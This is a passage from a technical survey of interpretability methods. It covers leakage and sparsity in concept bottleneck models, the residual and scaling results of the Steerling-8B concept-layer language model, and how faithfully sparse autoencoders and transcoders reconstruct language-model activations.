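One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Both applicants would then have a sports score of 1. Rounding doesn't remove all leakage, since gender could still push a borderline score across the threshold.

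*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer y that the unrounded scores ĉ add to the hard concept values c:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about y. For example, suppose that all applicants in a group list a sport, half are men and half are women, and the company interviewed 80% of the men and 60% of the women in the past. Knowing only that a sport is present leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty. A score that also reveals gender leaves 0.846 bits, so the leakage is 0.035 bits. A leakage figure this small can therefore reflect a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups' interview rates.

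*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two related measures for four designs. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the answer, compared with the concept's true value. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
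| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from one training run per design. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, which leaves more room for other information. Its leakage was about twice that of the standard design. ECBM scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore means little unless the prediction depends on the concepts.

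Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure of leakage depended on which classifier they used to detect the extra information. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

### How many concepts a prediction uses

A long list of concepts can defeat the purpose of the bottleneck even if every score is accurate. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the concepts were random. If a network represents each image with 500 numbers, and 500 "concepts" are random mixtures of those numbers, a linear head can unmix them and recover the network's original accuracy. Related studies found the same with about half as many concepts as numbers, and with random words as the concept names. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the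 names are meaningful. The effect weakens when each class can use only a few concepts.

Such limits usually cost some accuracy. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares a head with mostly zero weights and one without that restriction:

| Dataset | Sparse head | Dense head | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 87.50% | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 67.93% | 2.80 |
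| CUB-200 (birds) | 74.31% | 74.25% | −0.06 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.68% | 48.25% | 4.57 |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 74.09% | 2.14 |

For a photograph of a poodle, the dense model's largest contributions included the concepts "a cygnet" and "a marshmallow", and the explanation grouped 4,512 others into a single entry. The ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision.

Later designs lost less accuracy when they used fewer concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) found that accuracy rose only slightly as the number of effective concepts increased from 30 to 50, 100 and then all of them. The largest gain was again on Places365. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), the model chooses concepts separately for each image. It used an average of 21 per ImageNet decision, or 0.7% of those available, though accuracy was higher when selection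 was less strict. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) counted the concepts needed to reach 90% of the winning class's score and likewise found that models could use very few per decision with a small loss of accuracy.

These counts measure different things. The number of effective concepts limits the weights for each class, so a limit of five allows a two-class model at most ten concepts in total and a 1,000-class model up to 5,000. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore counts the concepts that contribute to each decision. Accuracies are also hard to compare because, as *AnyBottle* (2026) points out, each method uses a different underlying network and a different source of concepts. A short list of concepts can still be hard to interpret. *Clarity* (2026) found that sparse bottlenecks with nearly identical accuracy differed drastically in interpretability.

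### Side channels

Named concepts rarely cover everything that helps a prediction. Many designs therefore add a side channel, which carries information from the input to the head without passing through the concepts:

ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x))

Here ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the input. Suppose the job applicant also holds valuable patents, which none of the three concepts describes. A side channel might add 1.0, raising the total from 1.5 to 2.5. The prediction may well be better, but the explanation now includes a term that nobody can interpret.

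*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) found that leading side-channel models scored low on interpretability when developers trained them only for accuracy. Penalising reliance on the side channel during training improved interpretability substantially. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts a side channel as a route for leakage. This route is at least visible, because a developer can report how much of the prediction passes through it. Without a side channel, training is more likely to push useful extra information into the concept scores, where it is hidden behind the concept labels.

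### Steerling-8B and its five conditions

The company Guide Labs applied this design to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. It released the first version in February 2026 and a technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, in June. The model writes text by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable for a given kind of explanation if its training meets five conditions:

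1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of changing those variables. If ℓ is a token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, the predicted and observed changes in ℓ must differ by no more than a tolerance ξ.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for the changes that the test makes.
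4. Interpretation: each variable's description accurately states what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

They group the first three conditions as causal faithfulness and the last two as semantic faithfulness. The leaking sports score meets the first three but fails the fourth.

Guide Labs built a library of 33,732 named concepts. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, and software grouped 14 million distinct tags into clusters. The researchers discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. Another model then marked which concepts appear in each passage of a 1.5-trillion-token corpus. Most concepts are topics, but the library also includes about 80 tones of writing and 38 demographic references.

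Nine annotators saw the words most strongly associated with each concept in a sample of 100 from the library, without the concept's name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the library's name scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, names written by other annotators scored 3.50, and the name of a similar but different concept scored 2.72.

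This study tests the names in the library, not what each score encodes in the trained model. In a separate check, a language model judged whether the tokens each concept promotes match its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The score for a sports concept could pass both tests even if it also carried information about gender.

### An exact split with a residual

Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after the main network, a transformer with 32 layers. For each token, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h, and the concept layer splits it into three parts:

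h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for named concepts, each multiplied by its score. The second, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 further concepts that the model finds during training and that have no names in advance. The residual ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the logit of a token y with weights W_y splits the same way:

ℓ = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active for each token, so the sum is short enough to list.

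Madsen and colleagues define the residual ε as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts would add up to exactly h even if the concept vectors were random. The layer passes h on unchanged. Editing a concept score has an effect only if ε keeps its old value, because recalculating ε would cancel the edit. Whether the concepts matter depends on how much the residual carries, which training reduces by randomly dropping the residual.

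Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of each prediction as

share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a second run on better-balanced data, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. These figures combine named and discovered concepts, so the share from named concepts alone is smaller, by an amount the measure doesn't show. Using absolute values can also overstate the concepts' contribution. For example, if named concepts contribute +10, discovered concepts −9 and the residual +1, the share is 95%, but the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

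In a smaller experiment, with about 1.5 billion parameters, training without the residual raised the share to 100% by definition but reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the first release, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because a network may need the residual while it learns and rely on it less afterwards.

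A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The linear output layer partly addresses this, because a concept with a large contribution does change the logit. Semantic faithfulness is more doubtful, because training rewards scores that match the labels but doesn't ensure that only the labelled property affects the scores.

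### Changing the output through concepts

Steering tests the validity condition. It adds a concept's vector to the network's internal activations to push the text towards that concept. After the main training run, steering often failed. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the vector. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failures to training that had never included such additions.

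The second training run added practice with steering. A combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently, with a maximum of 2, rose from 1.020 to 1.148. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 with the earlier version. Controlling a model's topics is also easier than controlling its correctness. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, replaced Steerling-8B's concept scores with chosen values and tested other techniques on a conventional model. It concluded that such methods could not correct language models' errors.

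### Does the cost grow with scale?

Guide Labs argues that interpretability adds an overhead that doesn't grow with the model. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), who call this overhead a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, trained models of three sizes with and without a concept layer, using the same data and main network. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without the layer at each size.

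Madsen and colleagues followed with a larger set of experiments. They trained autoregressive language models, which predict one token at a time, and causal diffusion language models like Steerling-8B, each with and without the concept layer. For each computing budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss on unseen text, and fitted a curve in which the loss is proportional to C^α, where C is the amount of computation. The last two columns below follow from the fitted exponents.

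| Kind of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Causal diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues describe these shifts in the exponent, 0.010 and 0.019, as a small, fixed offset. They don't claim that models with concepts improve faster and eventually overtake the others, although the shifts would mean that if taken literally. Every model uses the same library, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The layer therefore puts smaller models at a greater disadvantage, which makes the curve steeper. The slopes show that the gap narrows at small sizes, but they don't measure how much of it remains at large ones.

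The direct comparison also covers a narrow range of compute. The paper's target budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although it describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. The models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest target budget.

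A forecast from the small models put Steerling-8B's loss at 2.61, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This shows that the loss of concept models is predictable, but not that it is as low as the loss of models without concepts. The fits for diffusion models without concepts give a rough bound on the difference. They put the lowest loss such models could reach at 2.66, which would leave Steerling-8B at most 0.06 behind. But the 90% confidence interval for that minimum extends down to 1.95, which would allow a gap of up to 0.77. The evidence is consistent with concepts adding a small fixed amount to the loss, but doesn't rule out a large one.

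The measures of interpretability improved with compute in both kinds of model. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept named and discovered concepts more distinct. More training data brought the words most strongly associated with each concept closer to its name.

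Steerling-8B had a concept share of 87.6%, below the forecast 91.5%. Its overlap between named and discovered concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 forecast from model size and data, even though the second forecast had fitted the small models better. Training the model to follow instructions then raised the overlap to 2.86.

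### Comparison with other language models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, so Steerling-8B's score was about 11% lower in relative terms. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after training to follow instructions. On a partly different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and five comparable models averaged 45.4%, a relative gap of 26%.

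These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, which put it at a disadvantage, and its developers found other faults in the main training run. The training text contained little mathematics or code, and late in training the schedule hid so many tokens that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. The second training run raised the MMLU score by 17 percentage points and the score on a test of school mathematics by 30. Much of the shortfall may therefore be unrelated to interpretability.

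### What stays opaque beneath the concept layer

The exact guarantee covers one step, from the concept scores and the residual to each output token's logit. Even in that step, a large contribution may not affect the prediction. If a concept adds 2 to every token's logit, the probabilities stay the same, so a reader needs to compare how much it adds to the logits of rival tokens.

Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The concept list doesn't explain how the 32 layers below it produced the scores. Steerling-8B also retrieves training passages that resemble its output, but its developers don't present these passages as causes of that output.

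Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients to trace an output back to the prompt, starting from a blank token. Because the model is trained on masked text, the blank appears in its training inputs. However, the method also runs the model on mixtures of the blank and the real token, which never occur as inputs in ordinary training. The resulting scores don't carry the same guarantee as the concept contributions. Ismail and colleagues use the same method to estimate which words in a prompt raised a concept's score.

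In the loan case described at the start, a concept list might show that "fraud" made the word "reject" more likely, but not whether the applicant's ethnicity had raised the fraud score. An auditor would have to estimate that effect with Integrated Gradients, or change the ethnicity in the application and rerun the model.

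## Sparse features that stand in for a language model's activations

Steerling-8B has readable concepts because its developers built them into its training. Most language models have no layer of built-in concepts. To explain such a model, researchers train a second network on its activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The second network rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and those features serve as the explanation. The model never uses the rewritten lists, so the explanation can be faithful only if they match the originals.

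### What the stand-ins receive and reconstruct

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Individual numbers inside the network are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers.

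A sparse autoencoder receives an activation x and tries to return the same activation:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list z, and the function σ sets most of the entries to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one feature. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2,304 numbers per token, and dictionaries of 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active for an average token.

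A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore imitates a step of the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes what an activation contains. LIME fits a separate surrogate to each prediction, but a single transcoder or autoencoder is used for every input. Researchers usually have another language model label each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

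### How developers set the number of active features

Standard training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a penalty λ. Developers care more about L0, the number of active features, but training works by following slopes, and L0 has none because the count stays the same as a feature weakens, until its strength reaches zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two side effects of penalising strength instead. Active features come out weaker than they should, and training can lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by making every strength tiny and every decoder direction longer. Developers usually prevent the second effect by fixing the length of the directions.

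Newer designs control L0 more directly. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each token. BatchTopK fixes the total number of features for a whole batch, so difficult tokens can use more than easy ones. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. It penalises L0 itself, using an approximate gradient. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with L0 targets of 80 and 160.

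### Two measures of fidelity

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, give the two usual measures side by side:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the language model's ordinary loss when it predicts the next token, H* is its loss when the reconstructions replace the real activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them.

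Suppose the average squared distance from the mean is 200 and the average squared error is 30. Explained variance is 1 − 30/200, or 0.85. If the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 11.0 with zeros, loss recovered is (3.2 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0), or 97.5%.

The second figure makes the result look better than it is, because the comparison is with a model whose activations are zeroed out, which performs very badly. The loss itself increases by 0.2, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability, as a geometric average. Training the model with about a third of the compute would have a similar effect, according to the scaling curve for ordinary autoregressive models in the Steerling-8B experiments. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a widely used collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this increase, called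 the delta loss, as its main measure.

### Fidelity at different levels of sparsity

Developers usually compare autoencoders by plotting fidelity against L0. He et al. found that L0 had little effect on explained variance, while a higher L0 generally reduced the delta loss. The extra features probably restore small parts of the activation that later layers depend on. Fidelity also varied with depth and with the type of activation, and an average over layers can hide these differences. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next three, and then gradually improved. Reconstructing attention outputs hurt performance more than reconstructing the residual stream or MLP outputs.

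On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 0.85 for a JumpReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 160. Brzozowski and Chung improved the tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity by tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction. This improved loss recovered at all four sparsity levels they tried, on both Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model. It also nearly eliminated dead features, which never activate and made up about 20% of a standard autoencoder with 4,096 features.

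A better curve doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders with L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and called the curve "necessary but not sufficient". One design, Matryoshka, had slightly worse fidelity than the others but did best on five of eight tests, including several that measure how cleanly features separate concepts. They also note that an infinitely large dictionary with one feature active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

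Sparsity can also distort what the features mean. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word also represents its first letter. Activating one feature instead of two lowers L0, but it makes the label "starts with S" inaccurate.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a wrong dictionary can reconstruct data better than the correct one. When L0 was below the true number of active features in artificial data, a trained autoencoder had lower reconstruction error than one built from the true features. To see why, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are active together half the time, and each is active alone a quarter of the time. If only one dictionary entry may be active, the correct dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), a squared error of 1, so its average error is 0.5. A dictionary that replaces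 (0, 1) with a blend of the two directions reconstructs (1, 1) exactly and returns (0.5, 0.5) for (0, 1). Its average error is 0.125, even though it has no entry for one of the true features.

### Equal error, different information

Two autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error and the same L0 but preserve different information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. One indicates whether a request concerns a pathogen, and the other indicates whether the request is polite. With a single active feature, one autoencoder might reproduce the pathogen number and return zero for politeness, while another does the opposite. Both explain 50% of the variance, but only the one that reproduces the pathogen number is useful to a safety auditor.

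Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a stricter result about readouts, which are linear formulas fitted to predict a target from the activations, with a penalty on large coefficients. Distortion is the squared difference between the predictions of a readout fitted to the real activations and those of one fitted to the reconstructions. Whatever the size of the penalty, there are two reconstructions with the same squared error, L0 and average distortion over all targets, but each has lower distortion than the other for some target.

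In Deshpande's numerical example, both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1, and the penalty on the readout's coefficients is 0.5. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit these figures if reconstruction A returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) and reconstruction B returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Suppose the target is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. A readout of the real activations predicts 0.50 for the first activation, because the penalty shrinks its coefficient. A readout of B also predicts 0.50, but a readout of A predicts 0.69, a distortion of 0.037. If the targets are swapped, the readout of A matches the readout of the real activations, and the readout of B has the distortion of 0.037.

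The proposition shows that such differences are possible, but not how large they are in practice. To measure them, Deshpande trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with an added penalty for distortion. With about 31 features active, average distortion on held-out text was 10.6% to 11.4% lower than with ordinary training in three pairs of runs, and reconstruction error was also marginally lower. Ordinary training had therefore discarded some information that it could have kept without increasing reconstruction error. However, only 67% to 69% of randomly chosen targets clearly benefited, and the new autoencoders did worse on a test of whether the model still completes a sentence with the right name.

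The features an autoencoder learns may also depend on its random starting point. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text from different starting points and counted a feature as shared if its match in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction. The pairs shared 54% of their features for GPT-2 but only 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Two researchers who trained autoencoders on the same text could therefore explain the same activation with largely different features.

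### Circuits traced through a stand-in

A list of active features describes a single point in the network. To explain how the model reached an output, researchers trace a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is enough to perform the task. They often replace the MLPs with transcoders and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that tracing circuits in the original network doesn't yet scale to frontier models, so researchers usually trace them in a modified network.

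Such a circuit inherits the transcoders' errors. Anything a transcoder fails to reproduce has no feature, so it can't appear in the circuit. Errors can also build up, because each transcoder works on what the earlier ones produced. If a signal passes through five transcoders that each preserve 90% of it, about 59% is left.

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing patches the stand-in separately for each prompt to add back what the transcoders missed. For example, if the real MLP raised a token's logit by 10 and the transcoder's features account for 7, the patch supplies the other 3. Like the residual in Steerling-8B, the patch makes the total exact by construction. That 3 has no label, and a researcher can't trace it back to earlier features. It is also correct only for that prompt. If the researcher switches off a feature to test the circuit, the real MLP might respond differently, but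 a fixed patch would still supply 3. Ladner and Althoff object that patching individual inputs partly defeats the purpose of finding a mechanism that the model uses in general.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that the conclusion can depend heavily on the stand-in. They adapted GPT-2's transcoder to unfamiliar text by adjusting only its decoder, so the same features were active with the same strengths. For a prompt that leads to the word "American", they measured how much more three features raised the logits of nationality words than of other words. The difference was −0.55 with the original decoder, which pointed away from the answer, and +1.39 with the adjusted one. They selected this one prompt, but the adjustment also reduced the average change in loss on prompts designed to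 cause hallucinations from 0.047 to 0.001.

Lim and colleagues use "faithfulness gap" in a third sense, to mean the distance between the directions the dictionary mainly covers and those the activations mainly use. Closing this distance does not by itself make an explanation faithful. When they rotated the decoder until the distance was zero and changed nothing else, a normalised form of comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

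### Feature overlap when the wording changes

Ladner and Althoff tested whether stand-ins keep the same features when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with many senses in each, and changed the text before it. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced all the content words with synonyms, and the largest was a full rewording by a language model. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so if 10 of the 20 stay, it is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

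| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
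| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means that about 5 of the 20 features remain. However, these are worst cases that actual sentences might not produce. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff computed the activations of its rewordings and drew a box around them, spanning the lowest to the highest value of each number in the activations. They then searched the box for the activation that changed the features most. Many points in such a box combine values that never occur together.

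In the main example, a request asks how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment bought online, and the change in wording was as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody". Four of the eight most active features concerned biology. The search found a point in the box where all four had dropped out of the top eight, but this doesn't show that the new wording removes them.

A change in features may also be faithful, because the model may respond differently to the new wording. The model's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the versions that replaced one word with a synonym.

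### Certified gaps by layer

To measure faithfulness separately from stability, Ladner and Althoff define δ-equivalence. A stand-in is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if, for every activation h in the set,

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder

The symbol ‖ ‖∞ stands for the largest difference in any single number of the list. The smallest δ that satisfies the condition is the worst-case approximation gap. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, but a search for activations that produce large differences gives a lower bound. Verification software gives an upper bound by following the whole box through the calculation and rounding outwards wherever it can't be exact. This upper bound is certified, meaning that the difference can't exceed it for any activation in the box, but it may be much too high.

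For GPT-2's autoencoder, the certified bound was below 1 at layer 1 and rose in later layers. The lower bound also rose, so imprecise verification can't fully explain the increase. Gaps also widened with depth in the other models' autoencoders. For Llama 3.2 1B at layer 1, the median gap was between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word was replaced with a synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 with a full rewording. Gaps for the Qwen model's autoencoder were roughly ten times as large as those for Llama's.

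δ is an absolute amount, and activations tend to grow in later layers, so a rising δ doesn't prove that the stand-in misses a growing share of the signal. Each certificate covers only one layer. Chaining them across the whole model would require larger boxes, about five times larger at layer 6 of GPT-2.

### A tighter bound with fewer active features

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the range of errors possible within each box. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features on ordinary inputs fell by 81%, from 74.4 to 13.9. This seems to contradict the usual trade-off, in which fewer features mean a worse reconstruction.

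Using fewer features usually makes an autoencoder less accurate on ordinary inputs, but it can lower the certified bound, which covers the worst point in a box-shaped region. The original training ignored this worst case. In the original autoencoder, an average of 8,433 of the 24,576 features could become active somewhere in a box, and each could add to the error. Retraining reduced this to 5,569. An autoencoder with no active features would return the same list of numbers every time. Its worst error would depend only on how far the activations stray from that list, so its bound could be fairly low even though it explained nothing.

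Reconstruction of ordinary inputs got worse. Ladner and Althoff say it "suffers slightly", but another of their tests suggests the decline may be substantial. In that test, they replaced the boxes built from rewordings with boxes of a fixed radius and retrained the autoencoder for each radius.

| Radius of the box | Original: median certified bound | Retrained: median certified bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
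| 0.01 | 10.98 | 30.38 | +176.8% |
| 0.05 | 67.71 | 40.26 | −40.5% |
| 0.1 | 320.36 | 94.60 | −70.5% |

The bound nearly tripled in the smallest box, where every activation is close to the ordinary one. The real error may not have tripled, since an upper bound can be loose. But the retrained autoencoder's bounds also varied little between inputs, with the middle half between 28.6 and 32.3, as they would if it made an error of about that size everywhere. The retraining therefore seems to have reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs in exchange for stability around them, which is compatible with the usual trade-off.

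The features also remained unstable, with only two or three of the top 20 certain to stay there throughout a box. This kind of training does not always make an autoencoder sparser. A version that updated fewer weights raised the number of active features to 143.8.

### Random baselines that score well

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder can get good test scores without learning anything meaningful about the model. They trained one version with its decoder directions fixed at random values and another with its encoder weights fixed at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

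The best random baseline came close to full training. Its explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for full training. When another language model used a feature's label to predict which texts would activate it, its accuracy was 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for full training. In sparse probing, which tests how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Causal editing tests whether one fact can be changed without affecting another, for example by changing the model's answer about which country Paris is in but not which language people speak there. The baseline scored 0.73 on this test and full training scored 0.72.

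The soft-frozen version can still learn a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on two tests. Their explained variance was 0.58 and 0.60, and their editing scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. In probing, however, frozen decoder directions matched full training at 0.70 when L0 was 225. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

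*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides a way to judge the small gaps, though it isn't a direct reply. Chanin repeats each test five times on one autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and calculates how large a difference must be to exceed the test's own noise. The threshold is 0.035 for probing with one feature, 0.016 for labels and 0.004 for editing. By this standard, the gap of 0.03 in probing could be noise, but the same gap for labels probably reflects a real advantage for full training. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different autoencoders and the thresholds don't account for the randomness of training.

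Chanin's results also support the complaint about the tests. On two other tests in Karvonen and colleagues' suite, scores at some settings fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it distinguished poorly between similar autoencoders.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common. Whether a sparse autoencoder fails in this way therefore depends on its design and the data.

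*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports more favourable results on artificial data in which some features depend on others. For the 4,096 most common features, the best autoencoder detected when a feature was present with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained with the correct labels. This study checks when features activate, whereas the other checks their directions.

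Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend comparing new designs with the frozen versions as a minimum check, because a design that clearly beats them would give stronger evidence that its features come from the model.

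## Models trained with most weights set to zero

A sparse autoencoder gives a sparse description of a dense model, in which each neuron is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, then looked for the circuit that performs each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits consist of the model's own parts, so they avoid the errors introduced by replacing those parts with an approximation. However, the extraction procedure can still produce a circuit that misrepresents how the model works.

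### Training with few connections

The models are small transformers that predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, the researchers keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with no forced zeros and usually reaches the target number of them halfway through. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero. The researchers also zero three quarters of the activations at many points in the network. They keep a table of which token tends to follow which dense, so that the sparse weights don't have to store those frequencies.

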